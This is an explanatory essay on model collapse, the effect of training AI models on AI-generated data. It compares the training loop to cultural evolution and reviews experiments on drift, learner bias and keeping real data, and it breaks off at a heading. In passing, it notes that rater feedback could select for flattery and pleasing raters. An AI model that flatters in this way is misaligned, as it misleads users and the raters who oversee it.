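# Does curation act as natural selection when AI models train on AI-shaped data?

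## What is the training loop, and what would count as selection in it?

A recursive training loop is a cycle in which AI models produce data, some of that data enters the next training set, and the next model learns from it. Most of the research concerns large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and image generators, which learn from pictures and their captions. Early systems learned almost entirely from material made by people. Later systems learn from a web that includes the output of earlier ones, and from material that developers generate for training. Synthetic data is data that a model produced, while real data comes from people or from measurements of the world.

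Researchers disagree about where the loop leads. In some experiments, quality and diversity fall over the generations, and rare content usually disappears first. This is called model collapse. In others, where the experimenters kept real data or filtered or checked the synthetic data, quality holds or rises. Filtering and checking are forms of curation, which is any process that decides which outputs enter later training data, from a user's pick to an automated filter. Curation looks much like natural selection, since many variants go in and few come out. Geneticists and anthropologists have spent fifty years building a mathematical theory of how learned information evolves, and we can use it to ask with some precision whether the likeness is more than verbal.

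### One turn of the loop

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot why a script that sorts dates puts October before February. The model drafts four answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. Two explain that the script compares the months as text, so "10" comes before "2". Another gives the same explanation but recommends rewriting the whole script, and the last blames a software bug that does not exist. The programmer tries one of the fixes, sees that it works, shortens the explanation and posts it on a forum.

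Some months later a crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, fetches the forum page. A developer's data pipeline removes duplicates, spam and pages that score low on an automated quality measure, but keeps the forum page. The next model trains on it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make text like the forum post slightly more probable. When someone else asks about a badly sorted list, the new model drafts its own answers and the cycle starts again.

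The steps select different things in different ways. The programmer used a verifier, which is a person, program or model that accepts, rejects or scores an output against a criterion. The criterion was whether the dates came out in order, and the verifier was external because the result of running the script didn't depend on the model's judgment. If the developer had asked the model in training to grade the answer, that would have been a self-verifier. The crawler applied almost no criterion, since it fetched whatever the links led to. The programmer also changed the answer, posting a shorter version than the one the model wrote.

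The loop also has a shorter route, in which a developer generates many answers, scores them and trains on the best without any of them reaching the web. Both routes mix human and machine work. In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues thought future models would inevitably train on such mixed content, and suggested that the human part of the cycle might be crucial to preventing collapse.

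### Dual-inheritance theory and its forces

According to dual-inheritance theory, people inherit through both genes and culture, and each system shapes the evolution of the other. "Culture" here means information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from one another by teaching, imitation and similar means. In the usual example, some populations taught their children to keep dairy animals, which gave an advantage to genes that let adults digest lactose.

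Darwin noticed a "curious parallel" between how species change and how languages do. A century later, in 1973, the Stanford geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published the first mathematical models of cultural evolution, prompted in part by public claims that genes fix intelligence (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024, *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*). They borrowed the equations of population genetics but let a trait pass to a child from unrelated adults as well as from parents. Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, a human ecologist, added the psychology of what learners do with the material they learn. Their book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) treats separately the forces that can change a culture, and later writers have kept most of its list.

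Some of these forces act regardless of what a variant is like. Random variation, the counterpart of mutation, comes from memory errors and lucky accidents. Drift is random change in how common variants are, caused by finite sampling. For example, a song can vanish from a village because the two people who knew it happened to have no pupils. Migration brings in variants from elsewhere, either because people move or because ideas spread between groups without people moving. *Evolutionary ethnobiology and cultural evolution* lists the second case separately.

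Other forces push in a direction. In guided variation, learners improve what they copied before passing it on. For example, a potter copies a teacher's pot, finds by trial and error that a thicker base cracks less often, and then teaches the thicker pot. In biased transmission, learners are more likely to copy some variants than others, as when an apprentice looks over the work of several potters and copies the pot that cracks least. The bias may depend on the content of the variant, as here, on the person (copying the most respected potter), or on frequency (copying what most potters do).

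Both processes fill the village with better pots, but they work differently. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, point out that guided variation transforms the variant and needs no variety in the population, whereas biased transmission leaves variants as they are, changes only how common they are, and gets its strength from the variety available. A minimal version of each makes the difference plain. Let *p* be the share of potters who make the better pot. If guided variation converts a fraction *a* of the remaining potters in each generation, the new share is

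p′ = p + a(1 − p).

If learners instead favour the better pot with strength *b*, it is

p′ = p + b·p(1 − p).

If *a* and *b* are both 0.1 and one potter in a hundred makes the better pot, guided variation raises the share to about 11% in one generation, while biased transmission raises it to about 1.1%. If nobody makes the better pot, guided variation still raises the share to 10%, but biased transmission leaves it at zero in every generation. Similarly, a user choosing among four wrong drafts cannot select a correct one.

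Natural selection, the remaining force, works through what happens to the people who carry a variant. In a passage quoted in *Trust and Cooperation*, Richerson and Boyd describe beliefs that spread because their holders are more likely to survive or to become prominent, and so to have imitators. Boyd and Richerson have been reluctant to call biased transmission "cultural selection". Acerbi and Mesoudi, following Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, do use the term, because some traits become more common relative to others without being modified. This wider usage suits the training loop better. Under it, selection is any systematic change in the frequency of variants that occurs because some are retained or copied more than others. Guided variation is not selection under either usage.

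The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that selection is the main force shaping culture. People don't retell Cinderella word for word. Each narrator rebuilds the story, and the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother keep returning because they are easy to remember and to reinvent. Sperber calls such stable points attractors, and argues that selection needs far more faithful copying than human transmission supplies. Acerbi and Mesoudi treat selection and reconstruction as the ends of a continuum, and think the balance in any domain has to be measured. Language models also reconstruct. A model seldom reproduces a forum post it was trained on; it composes a new explanation, and may shift it toward forms to which it already gives high probability, a tendency called learner bias. If answers grow more alike over several generations, curators may have kept picking the same kind, or each model may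 have rebuilt the same kind without such selection, and we can't tell which from the finished text alone.

### Weights and text as two inheritance systems

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that machines now affect cultural variation, transmission, and selection. They define variation as the existence of different cultural traits in a population, transmission as the passing on of those traits through social learning, and selection as a change in how common traits are because some are adopted more than others.

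Their main example of variation is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly with a move it gave a human player a one in 10,000 chance of making. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with no human games and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. The measured quality of human play had hardly changed since 1950, but it then improved abruptly, and people also began to find moves that neither earlier players nor the program had made. Language models differ because they mainly learn to reproduce human output, though they can combine material from more fields and languages than any one person knows. They can also transmit knowledge, both by preserving it as a library does and by teaching it. But they perform poorly in languages with little training text, and biases tend to strengthen as material passes repeatedly through the same kind of learner.

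Brinkmann and colleagues describe selection by both machines and people. Recommender systems choose what people see, while people choose among competing models, curate training data, and rate outputs in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model toward the ones they prefer. Brinkmann and colleagues compare the model to a student who offers an array of solutions and the raters to teachers who pick the most suitable. They also note a possible drawback, which is that this could create a selection pressure toward pleasing the raters.

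Their article is conceptual, and it presents its list of effects as tentative conjectures. It makes a good case that machines take part in selection, but it does not measure how much of the resulting change selection explains, compared with drift or learner bias. That measurement had still not been done in 2026, when *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Han, Leibo and colleagues, listed the analysis of human feedback "as cultural selection on AI" among its proposals for research.

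The training loop matches dual inheritance more closely if we treat model weights as one inheritance system and the combined human and machine text record as the other. Weights pass from model to model when a developer copies an existing network and trains it further. The text record is passed on through web pages, books, code and stored outputs, which many developers can use at once. A model's weights determine what it adds to the record, and the record alters the weights of later models. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes much the same loop, in which language models are products of culture that also change it by filtering and recombining information. On this reading, each evolutionary force has a possible counterpart in the training loop.

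| Force | Where it might act in the loop |
|---|---|
| Random variation | Chance in the drawing of words makes drafts differ |
| Drift | The training set holds a finite sample of what models and people wrote, so rare variants can drop out by luck |
| Migration | New human writing, measurements or another developer's outputs enter the record |
| Guided variation | A user corrects or shortens an answer before posting it |
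| Biased transmission | A user, rater or filter keeps some outputs and discards others |
| Natural selection | A model that loses its users writes less of the record and may have no successor |

The comparison of model weights to genes and text to culture is loose in at least one place. Reading does not change a person's genes, but training on text sets a model's weights, and a developer who trains a network from scratch passes on nothing through weights. This imbalance does not necessarily rule out the comparison, because *Not by Selection Alone* describes a mode of gene-culture coevolution in which one inheritance system crowds out the other. Whether weights and text behave enough like genes and culture for the theory's results to carry over needs to be tested directly.

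### The conditions for selection

Selection occurs when variants differ, later generations inherit the differences, and those differences cause some variants to persist or be copied more than others. Genes are one way to meet these conditions. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) argues that a population of language-model agents (models that act on their own to complete a task) also meets them, with variation coming from different underlying models and different instructions.

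The forum case clearly has variation, since the drafts disagreed. Differential retention requires that the content of the drafts affect which one is posted. If the programmer had posted whichever draft came first, without reading it, one answer would still have entered the record and three would not, but the result would be drift, because their content would have played no part. Inheritance, the easiest condition to overlook, requires that the post make the next model more likely to give that kind of answer, and one page among billions may not affect the model enough to do so. Even perfect curation changes nothing if the model doesn't learn what distinguished the chosen answers from the rest.

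What counts as a variant also matters. When the programmer chose a fix that worked, they also chose its tone, length and degree of confidence. Geneticists call it hitchhiking when a neutral trait spreads alongside a useful one, and Fogarty and colleagues describe work on cultural hitchhiking, in which pottery designs spread with farming. An overconfident manner could spread with correct code in the same way, even though nobody selected for it.

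The conditions also don't guarantee improvement in any ordinary sense. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* defines adaptive traits as those that favour their own survival and reproduction. By this definition, flattery is adaptive if raters like it.

### What a ratchet needs besides

In a ratchet, gains persist and later gains build on them, so change accumulates in one direction. Human technology has accumulated this way, beyond anything one person could invent in a lifetime. Selection alone does not produce a ratchet, because it uses up variety. Once every potter makes the best existing pot, there is nothing left to choose between. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* names a capacity for innovation and high-fidelity transmission as the main requirements, though it says there may be others, such as the size and connectedness of the group.

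Copying fidelity limits how much improvement can accumulate, even when innovation is steady. Suppose each generation adds one unit of improvement and passes on a fraction *f* of everything accumulated so far. The total can never exceed 1/(1 − *f*), so it levels off near two units if half of the gains survive each handover, ten if 90% survive, and a hundred if 99% survive.

Laboratory chains, in which each participant passes an object or a solution to the next, support this. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews experiments with paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets, and reports that improvements are more likely to accumulate when people can teach or talk to each other. It also reports that participants need not understand why a design works, as long as they selectively copy the successful ones. This suggests that improvements could also accumulate in the training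 loop, where a filter may identify correct answers without evaluating the reasons behind them.

Selective copying, however, requires that people can see what succeeds, and sometimes they can't. Bitter manioc contains cyanide, and people make it edible by long leaching and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* reports that residues too small to taste still do serious harm over years. A cook who judged by taste and dropped the tedious steps would seem to have improved the recipe. The practice lasts because people copy it faithfully despite what their own judgement suggests.

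*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) includes among its conditions for machine-discovered strategies to take hold among people that the strategies have a recognisable advantage and are easy enough to learn and pass on. Capabilities and values differ sharply in how easily an advantage can be recognised. Many capabilities can be checked, for example by seeing whether dates sort correctly or a proof goes through. Few such checks exist for honesty, fairness or the readiness to tell users they are mistaken, and the most readily available signal is often whether somebody liked the answer. For capabilities, then, the evidence has to show whether curation retains better variants, and later models copy them faithfully enough, for gains to outpace drift and learner bias while new variation keeps arriving. For values, it has to show whether anything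 in the loop can recognise the better variant, and what spreads if nothing can.

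## What happens when nothing is curated?

To attribute a change to curation, we need to know what would have happened in the loop without it. Two teams tested this in influential 2023 papers, one mainly on text and the other on images.

### The first experiments

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues asked what would happen to later GPT models once language models had written much of the web. They fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the collection into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next model. They repeated the cycle for nine generations in five separate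 runs.

Their measure was perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after it. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, still far below the original 115. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. But that version made ten passes over the data instead of five, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the retained text.

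The sample text looks worse than the scores. Given a passage about medieval church building, the first model wrote about Perpendicular Revival architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits by the colour of their tails. Nearly all text generators tend to repeat themselves, so Shumailov and colleagues reran the experiment with a penalty on repetition, to rule it out as the cause. The models did even worse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. The researchers also used the first model to score text from later generations. More and more of that text was highly predictable, but a small but growing share was text the first model would almost never have written.

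In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained successive image generators, each from scratch. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. One series of models generated faces and another handwritten digits. In the harshest version, every model after the first trained only on synthetic images. Quality and diversity both fell: fewer images resembled real ones, and the images covered less of the real range. By the tenth generation the digits were illegible, and the ten clusters for 0 to 9 had merged into one. The faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger with each generation. When the researchers set the generators to favour typical images, quality held up but diversity fell even faster.

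### Why rare content goes first

Suppose that some form, such as an unusual word, makes up a fraction *p* of what a model writes. A single draw misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so a batch of *M* independent draws contains no copy of it with probability

(1 − p)^M ≈ e^(−pM).

If *p* is 1/100,000 and *M* is 100,000, we expect one copy, but the chance of getting none is about 37%. A form ten times as common goes missing in only one batch in 22,000, whereas a form ten times rarer goes missing in 90% of batches. (Shumailov and colleagues print the chance of loss as one minus the form's probability, which is correct only for a batch of one. Their argument doesn't depend on it.)

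If the next model reproduces the frequencies in its training set, a missing form never returns, and a surviving form can again be lost by chance. The probability that our form has disappeared rises to 53% after two generations and 84% after ten. The roughly one in six such forms that survive ten generations have about six copies each on average, so the expected number of copies is still one. The average across thousands of these forms therefore stays about the same, even though most of them have disappeared.

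Real models don't lose phrases this easily, because they can give some probability to a phrase missing from their training set. But they can't learn much about a village or a disease that no document mentions.

### Resampling as genetic drift

Population geneticists call this lottery the Wright-Fisher model. In each generation, it replaces the whole population with *n* random draws from the previous one, and any draw may copy the same parent again. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, point out that a language model trained on its own output follows the same scheme, with words in place of gene variants. If a form has frequency *x* now, its frequency *x*′ in the next generation has

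E[x′] = x and Var(x′) = x(1 − x)/n.

The expected frequency therefore stays constant while the variance grows. If the form starts at frequency *x*₀, the variance after *t* generations is *x*₀(1 − *x*₀)[1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*]. Eventually, the form either takes over or disappears.

We can follow the whole population with a measure of diversity, *H*, the probability that two random picks are different forms. Pick an item from a training set of *n*, put it back, and pick again. With probability 1/*n* you get the same item twice. Otherwise the two items are independent draws from the previous model, and they differ with probability *H*. On average, each generation therefore multiplies diversity by 1 − 1/*n*, which gives

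H_t = H₀(1 − 1/n)^t.

With *n* = 200, diversity halves in about 139 generations. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives the same law for a simplified language model that learns next-token probabilities by counting. It also proves that the chain always ends with a single token, and that each token's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. Common forms usually survive, but only because they started with more copies.

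With *n* = 100,000, diversity takes about 69,000 generations to halve, even though more than a third of the forms with one expected copy disappear in the first generation. *H* depends mostly on common forms, so losing rare ones barely changes it. Drift can therefore remove rare content quickly while overall diversity barely falls, but it doesn't easily explain digits that become illegible within ten generations. Drift could reduce diversity faster if the effective sample were much smaller than the dataset. Seddik and colleagues note that this is likely in language, where a model learns different probabilities for each context and may have few examples of any one context.

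Images vary continuously, so theorists usually model them with a Gaussian, or bell curve. Each generation estimates the mean and variance from a fixed number of samples, then draws new samples from the fitted curve. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, even if each estimate is right on average. This happens because each fit multiplies the variance by a random factor. Suppose the factor is either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. Its average is 1, but multiplying by both leaves three quarters of the variance, and many such pairs leave almost none.

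In a few chains, variance grows instead of shrinking. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) simulated 10,000 chains in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, each with a known mean, a starting variance of 1 and 100 samples per generation. The variance had fallen below 0.05 in about a tenth of the chains after 100 generations and in more than 70% after 500, when the largest variance exceeded 10,000. A developer who runs one chain will probably see variety disappear, but the rare exceptions make the average error over all chains grow very large.

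### Change with a direction but no selector

Sampling cannot explain the cross-hatching on the faces, because redrawing from photographs cannot produce a pattern that the photographs lack. Alemohammad and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture causes it. Shumailov and colleagues list three sources of error: finite sampling, a model that cannot represent the data exactly, and a training procedure that favours some solutions. The last two are forms of learner bias and would remain even with infinite data.

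Psychologists have studied learner bias for much longer than computer scientists have. In 1932 Frederic Bartlett passed material along chains of people to expose their hidden biases (recounted in Chazelle and Wang, 2016, *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*). The modern version is iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from examples that the previous learner produced. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out where such a chain ends up. Each learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible language. The learner hears examples, updates the prior to a posterior, and then adopts a language at random according to its posterior probability.

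Suppose learners give form A a prior of 80% and form B 20%. Each hears one example, and speakers produce the wrong form one time in ten. If the original speaker used B, the first learner adopts A with probability 37%. The probability rises to 57% for the second learner and 77% for the fifth, then settles at 80%. If the original speaker used A, the probability falls to 80%.

The proof takes one line. Write *P*(*h*) for the prior probability of language *h* and *P*(*d*) for the probability of hearing data *d* when speakers' languages follow the prior. Then

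Σ_d P(h | d) P(d) = P(h),

so once the languages in use match the prior, the next generation's will match it too. As long as every language can eventually give way to every other, the chain reaches this state from any starting point. The original examples are a single piece of evidence whose influence fades, whereas the prior acts on every learner. Nobody in the chain compares A with B and keeps the better one, but A gains ground in a predictable way.

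Variety can persist under this result. In the example, B stays at 20% indefinitely. If learners instead always adopt the most probable language, the outcome depends on how strong the prior is. With an 80% prior for A, one example of B is enough to make B more probable, so learners follow what they hear and the two forms end up equally common. With a 95% prior, one example is not enough, so every learner picks A and B disappears at once.

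In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues apply this theory to language models, arguing that the models behave like these maximising learners and that a chain of them settles on a peak of the prior. The 80% example shows that the second claim needs further conditions, so their experiments matter more than the proposition. In one experiment, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral had to work out which of five objects switched on a light. Each model inferred a rule from examples in its prompt and wrote new examples for the next one. Over the generations, the models put nearly all their probability on one of the 243 possible rules.

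The researchers then planted a bias by renaming an object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn the screen off afterwards. Rules under which the screen didn't switch on the light became more probable with each generation, and this happened more easily when the examples were weak evidence about the other objects. Without any check on the rules, the final rules explained on average only 4.8 to 6.4 of the eight original examples, depending on the model.

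In another experiment, a model repeatedly invented acronyms, using its own previous list as a guide. The share of new acronyms that were common words reached about 94% when 4 of the 20 starting acronyms were common words, and 44% when only 2 were.

Those models learned from their prompts, with no change to their weights. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) extends the comparison to fine-tuning and traces the expected changes to specific biases, such as a preference for frequent forms that comes from training on next-token prediction. Each generation in its chains passes on 50,000 passages, far more than people pass on in laboratory chains. This larger volume should slow the amplification but not stop it.

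*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) goes further and argues that what researchers usually see as drift in model collapse is content gradually adapting to models' preferences. The OPT-125m experiment gives this some support. Its models generated text using five-way beam search, which tracks five candidate continuations and favours the most probable, rather than drawing tokens at random. Each training set therefore exaggerated what the previous model already gave high probability, so we would expect predictable text to build up. Beam search discards alternatives while composing a single output, but no curator chose among finished outputs, so the effect counts as learner bias.

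One setting can determine the direction of change in image generators. Yoon and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on its own pictures while varying the guidance scale, which controls how strongly a picture follows its prompt. Over the generations, the pictures grew blurrier at low guidance and became oversaturated and full of repeated patterns at high guidance. This happened on all four datasets, which included cartoon characters, handwriting and photographs. Drift alone would not have changed such different material in the same way.

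More data counters both random error and bias, but bias requires much more of it. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly estimated a Gaussian mean, random errors partly cancelled, so sample sizes had to grow only slightly faster than the generation number to keep the estimate near the truth. When each estimate also erred slightly in a fixed direction, sample sizes had to grow faster than the square of the generation number. Chazelle and Wang reached a similar conclusion about languages, finding that lengthening the training sessions slightly but steadily keeps a chain from losing what it started with.

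### What "collapse" means

Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three concern average error on real data: a catastrophic rise (with no agreed threshold), any rise compared with training on real data alone, or a rise without limit. Four concern the model's output: its variance shrinks to nothing, clusters in the real data vanish or blur together, rare content disappears, or the model invents content that the real data would never contain. The last defines collapse as a change in the scaling law, the rule that relates a model's performance to the amount of training data.

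| Result | What it shows under these definitions |
|---|---|
| Resampled tokens (Shumailov and colleagues; Seddik and colleagues) | Rare content disappears, and eventually all variety does |
| Gaussian chain (Shumailov and colleagues; Alemohammad and colleagues) | Variance shrinks to zero, and expected error rises without limit |
| OPT-125m on its own text (Shumailov and colleagues) | Error rises to a plateau, and invented content appears |
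| Faces and digits (Alemohammad and colleagues) | Error rises and diversity falls; the digit clusters merge |
| Bayesian chains (Griffiths and Kalish) | Error rises if the prior differs from the real data, but variety need not fall |
| Language models inferring rules (Ren and colleagues) | Variety among rules falls almost to zero |

The Gaussian chain meets its two definitions for different reasons. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the expected error grows because the estimated mean moves away from the true one, not because the tails vanish. They also argue that the OPT-125m result doesn't fit the definitions at the start of its own paper. In the 2023 version, perplexity rose, then fell and levelled off between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. They conclude that invented text appeared, but perplexity did not rise without limit, clusters did not blur and rare content was not lost.

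Such differences can lead researchers to draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues had a face generator whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then stayed level. They called this collapse because the error had risen at all. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who used the word only for unlimited growth in error, took the same curve as evidence that the model had not collapsed.

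According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), the field had not settled on a general definition of model collapse by December 2025. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026), Xie and Hu use the term broadly for performance that degrades as synthetic data accumulates. They describe collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and as generally irreversible. However, the proofs of inevitability assume a fixed sample size, and Xu and colleagues keep the error bounded without new real data by using growing samples. Collapse is also irreversible only while the loop stays closed, since a word that has died out can return as soon as someone adds a document that contains it.

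Xie and Hu list warning signs that are more useful in practice: the most frequent tokens become more probable, there are fewer distinct word sequences, and performance on rare subjects deteriorates early. Drift, learner bias and selection can all produce these signs, so seeing them in a single run of the loop doesn't identify the cause. Running the loop several times from the same data would help, because drift makes the runs diverge while bias and selection move them all in the same direction. Rerunning it without the curator would then show how much of that shared movement came from the learner.

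## Is keeping real data enough?

Models collapsed fastest in the experiments where each generation's output replaced all the earlier data, so that only the first model trained on real data. But most old web pages stay online when new ones appear, so researchers have compared three regimes. Under replacement, each model trains only on its predecessor's output. Under accumulation, it trains on the original real data plus all earlier models' output. Under accumulation with a fixed budget, the data also accumulate, but each model trains on a random sample of constant size, as a developer with limited computing power might have to do.

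### Replacement and accumulation

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement with accumulation, starting with a case that can be solved exactly. The real data are *T* pairs of inputs and outputs, where each output is a weighted sum of *d* inputs plus random noise of variance σ². The first model estimates the weights by linear regression. It then produces new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the next model learns from those. The error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the true weighted sum.

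Under replacement, each model inherits its predecessor's estimate and adds an independent error of its own. After *n* generations, the expected error is

E = σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n.

Under accumulation, each new batch centres on the current estimate, so adding it to the pool moves the estimate only through the batch's noise. The *i*-th batch makes up 1/*i* of the pool when it arrives. This scales the effect of its noise by 1/*i*, and the effect on squared error by 1/*i*². The expected error is therefore

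E = σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error never rises more than 65% above the first model's, however long the loop runs. This holds even though the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

Later models also train on more data under accumulation, which might explain the difference by itself. To check, Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out a case in which the *n*-th model trains on *n* times as many pairs as the first, all from the model before it. The error then grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

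| Training data for the *n*-th model | Error after 10 generations (first model = 1) | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| *T* pairs from the previous model | 10 | 100 |
| *nT* pairs from the previous model | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All real and synthetic pairs so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |

This calculation assumes that each model's errors are random. Suppose instead that every model shifts its output by the same small amount *b*, as a biased learner might. After 100 generations of replacement, the estimate is off by about 100*b*. Under accumulation, the *i*-th batch shifts the estimate by only *b*/*i*, but the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so the total shift does too. It reaches about 4.2*b* after 100 generations. Accumulation therefore limits drift but only slows the effect of learner bias.

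Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The stories count as real data here only because none of the models being trained in the experiment wrote them. The smallest model, with 9 million weights, started with a perplexity of about 6.2. Under replacement, perplexity rose to 10.9 in the fourth generation and 18 in the tenth. Under accumulation, it fell to 5.7 in the fourth. Replacement with synthetic datasets as large as the accumulated ones gave 8.9, so the amount of data explains only part of the gap. When the researchers made the generators favour probable words much more strongly, perplexity under replacement passed 300 by the fourth generation, but under accumulation it stayed below 6.

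Perplexity probably fell to 5.7 because the models were undertrained and more training of almost any kind helped, rather than because the synthetic stories taught them something. In a side experiment with a fifth of the stories, perplexity fell from 12.9 to 9.8 by the fourth accumulated generation, but a first-generation model reached 7.3 after three passes over the real stories alone.

Results for other kinds of data varied. A generator of three-dimensional shapes for drug molecules got worse as soon as synthetic data replaced the real data, then changed little. Under accumulation, its error stayed roughly constant for eight generations. An image generator trained on celebrity photographs ended up producing a single face under replacement. Under accumulation, its error still rose, but much more slowly. The faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories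 disappeared. The same network could still reproduce glasses and hats accurately when given a photograph that contained them, but it rarely generated them on its own, and later models learn from what a generator produces.

### Accumulating on a fixed budget

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the comparison in three settings that earlier researchers had used to demonstrate collapse. One was the Gaussian chain. Under accumulation, with *n* new samples per generation and a starting variance of σ₀², the expected variance settles at

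σ₀² · sin(π/√n) / (π/√n).

When data accumulate, the variance levels off at 98% of its original value for *n* = 100 and 84% for *n* = 10, whereas under replacement it shrinks to zero. As with regression, the *i*-th generation removes only about 1/(*ni*²) of the variance, so the total loss is limited.

Full accumulation takes more compute with each generation, though, because every model trains on more data than the one before. Kazdan and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which the data accumulates but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. They tried this in five settings, including fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 language models and training small models on TinyStories. Error on real data was always higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

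We can see why from the regression argument. Each model now learns from only a sample of the pool, which adds some error. But its output still joins a pool that grows every generation, so the pool changes less and less, and later models sample from a nearly stable source. Rare content is still at risk, though, which the average doesn't show. The pool never loses an original document, but after 100 generations, real documents make up only 1% of a typical sample, and any particular one is unlikely to be in it.

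### Can a small synthetic share do harm?

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied a developer who keeps a fixed set of real data and, in each round, fine-tunes the model on all of it plus some of the model's latest output, discarding older synthetic data. They proved that this loop is stable if the first model is close enough to the best one its architecture allows, that best model is close enough to the real data, and the ratio of synthetic to real items is low enough. If the architecture can match the real data perfectly, any ratio below one synthetic item to two real ones is low enough, and this limit falls as the match gets worse.

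"Stable" here means a model that starts slightly off moves back toward the best one. For example, with a perfect architecture and one synthetic item for every four real ones, each round removes at least two thirds of the remaining error. The proof assumes unlimited real data, but a second theorem shows that with finite data the model stays near the best one with high probability.

The condition guarantees stability, but a loop can also be stable without meeting it. When Bertrand and colleagues retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the generator stayed stable with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. On a set of faces, it was stable only with fewer than half as many synthetic images as real ones. With synthetic images alone, quality kept getting worse on both sets.

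Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that a synthetic share as low as 1% can stop larger training sets from improving a model. Their theory also uses linear regression, but here a share *p* of the *n* training examples comes from a source that follows slightly different weights. The quality of that source is *c*², the average squared gap between its outputs and the true ones, apart from noise. With plenty of data, the model learns a weighted average of the two sets of weights, which is off by a fraction *p* of the gap. The error is therefore approximately

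E ≈ σ²d/n + p²c².

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. Suppose *d* is 100 and both σ² and *c*² are 1. With a synthetic share of 10%, the second term is 0.01, which exceeds the first once *n* passes 10,000. With a share of 1%, the second term is 0.0001 and exceeds the first only after a million examples. In this model, even a tiny synthetic share limits how much more data can help, but a developer may need a very large dataset to notice.

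Dohmatob and colleagues saw the predicted plateau in small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits. In language models trained on simple stories, synthetic data slowed improvement. The researchers expected a plateau to follow but did not reach one. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues also report, in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, that language models tended to perform worse when more of their training data was synthetic.

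The two theories disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the generator. In the basic version of *Strong Model Collapse*, the generator's mismatch with reality stays the same no matter how much real data the developer collects. In the loops that Bertrand and colleagues and Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied, each generator learns from the real data, so more real data makes its output more accurate. Dohmatob and colleagues also analysed such a loop, and found that when they retrained the generator every round and kept the real share constant, larger datasets helped again at the usual rate. In their simulations, though, the loop still did worse than a model trained only on the real half of the data.

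Another difference is that Bertrand and colleagues ask whether error stays under control over successive generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows. Error can stay under control over the generations even when adding more data no longer reduces it.

Both kinds of mismatch probably occur on the web. Errors from finite samples shrink as developers collect more data. A habit that comes from a network's architecture or training method, such as a preference for certain phrases, may not shrink at all, and someone who downloads web text can't retrain the models that wrote it. For habits like these, a fixed *c*² seems a more realistic assumption.

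### Real data as migration

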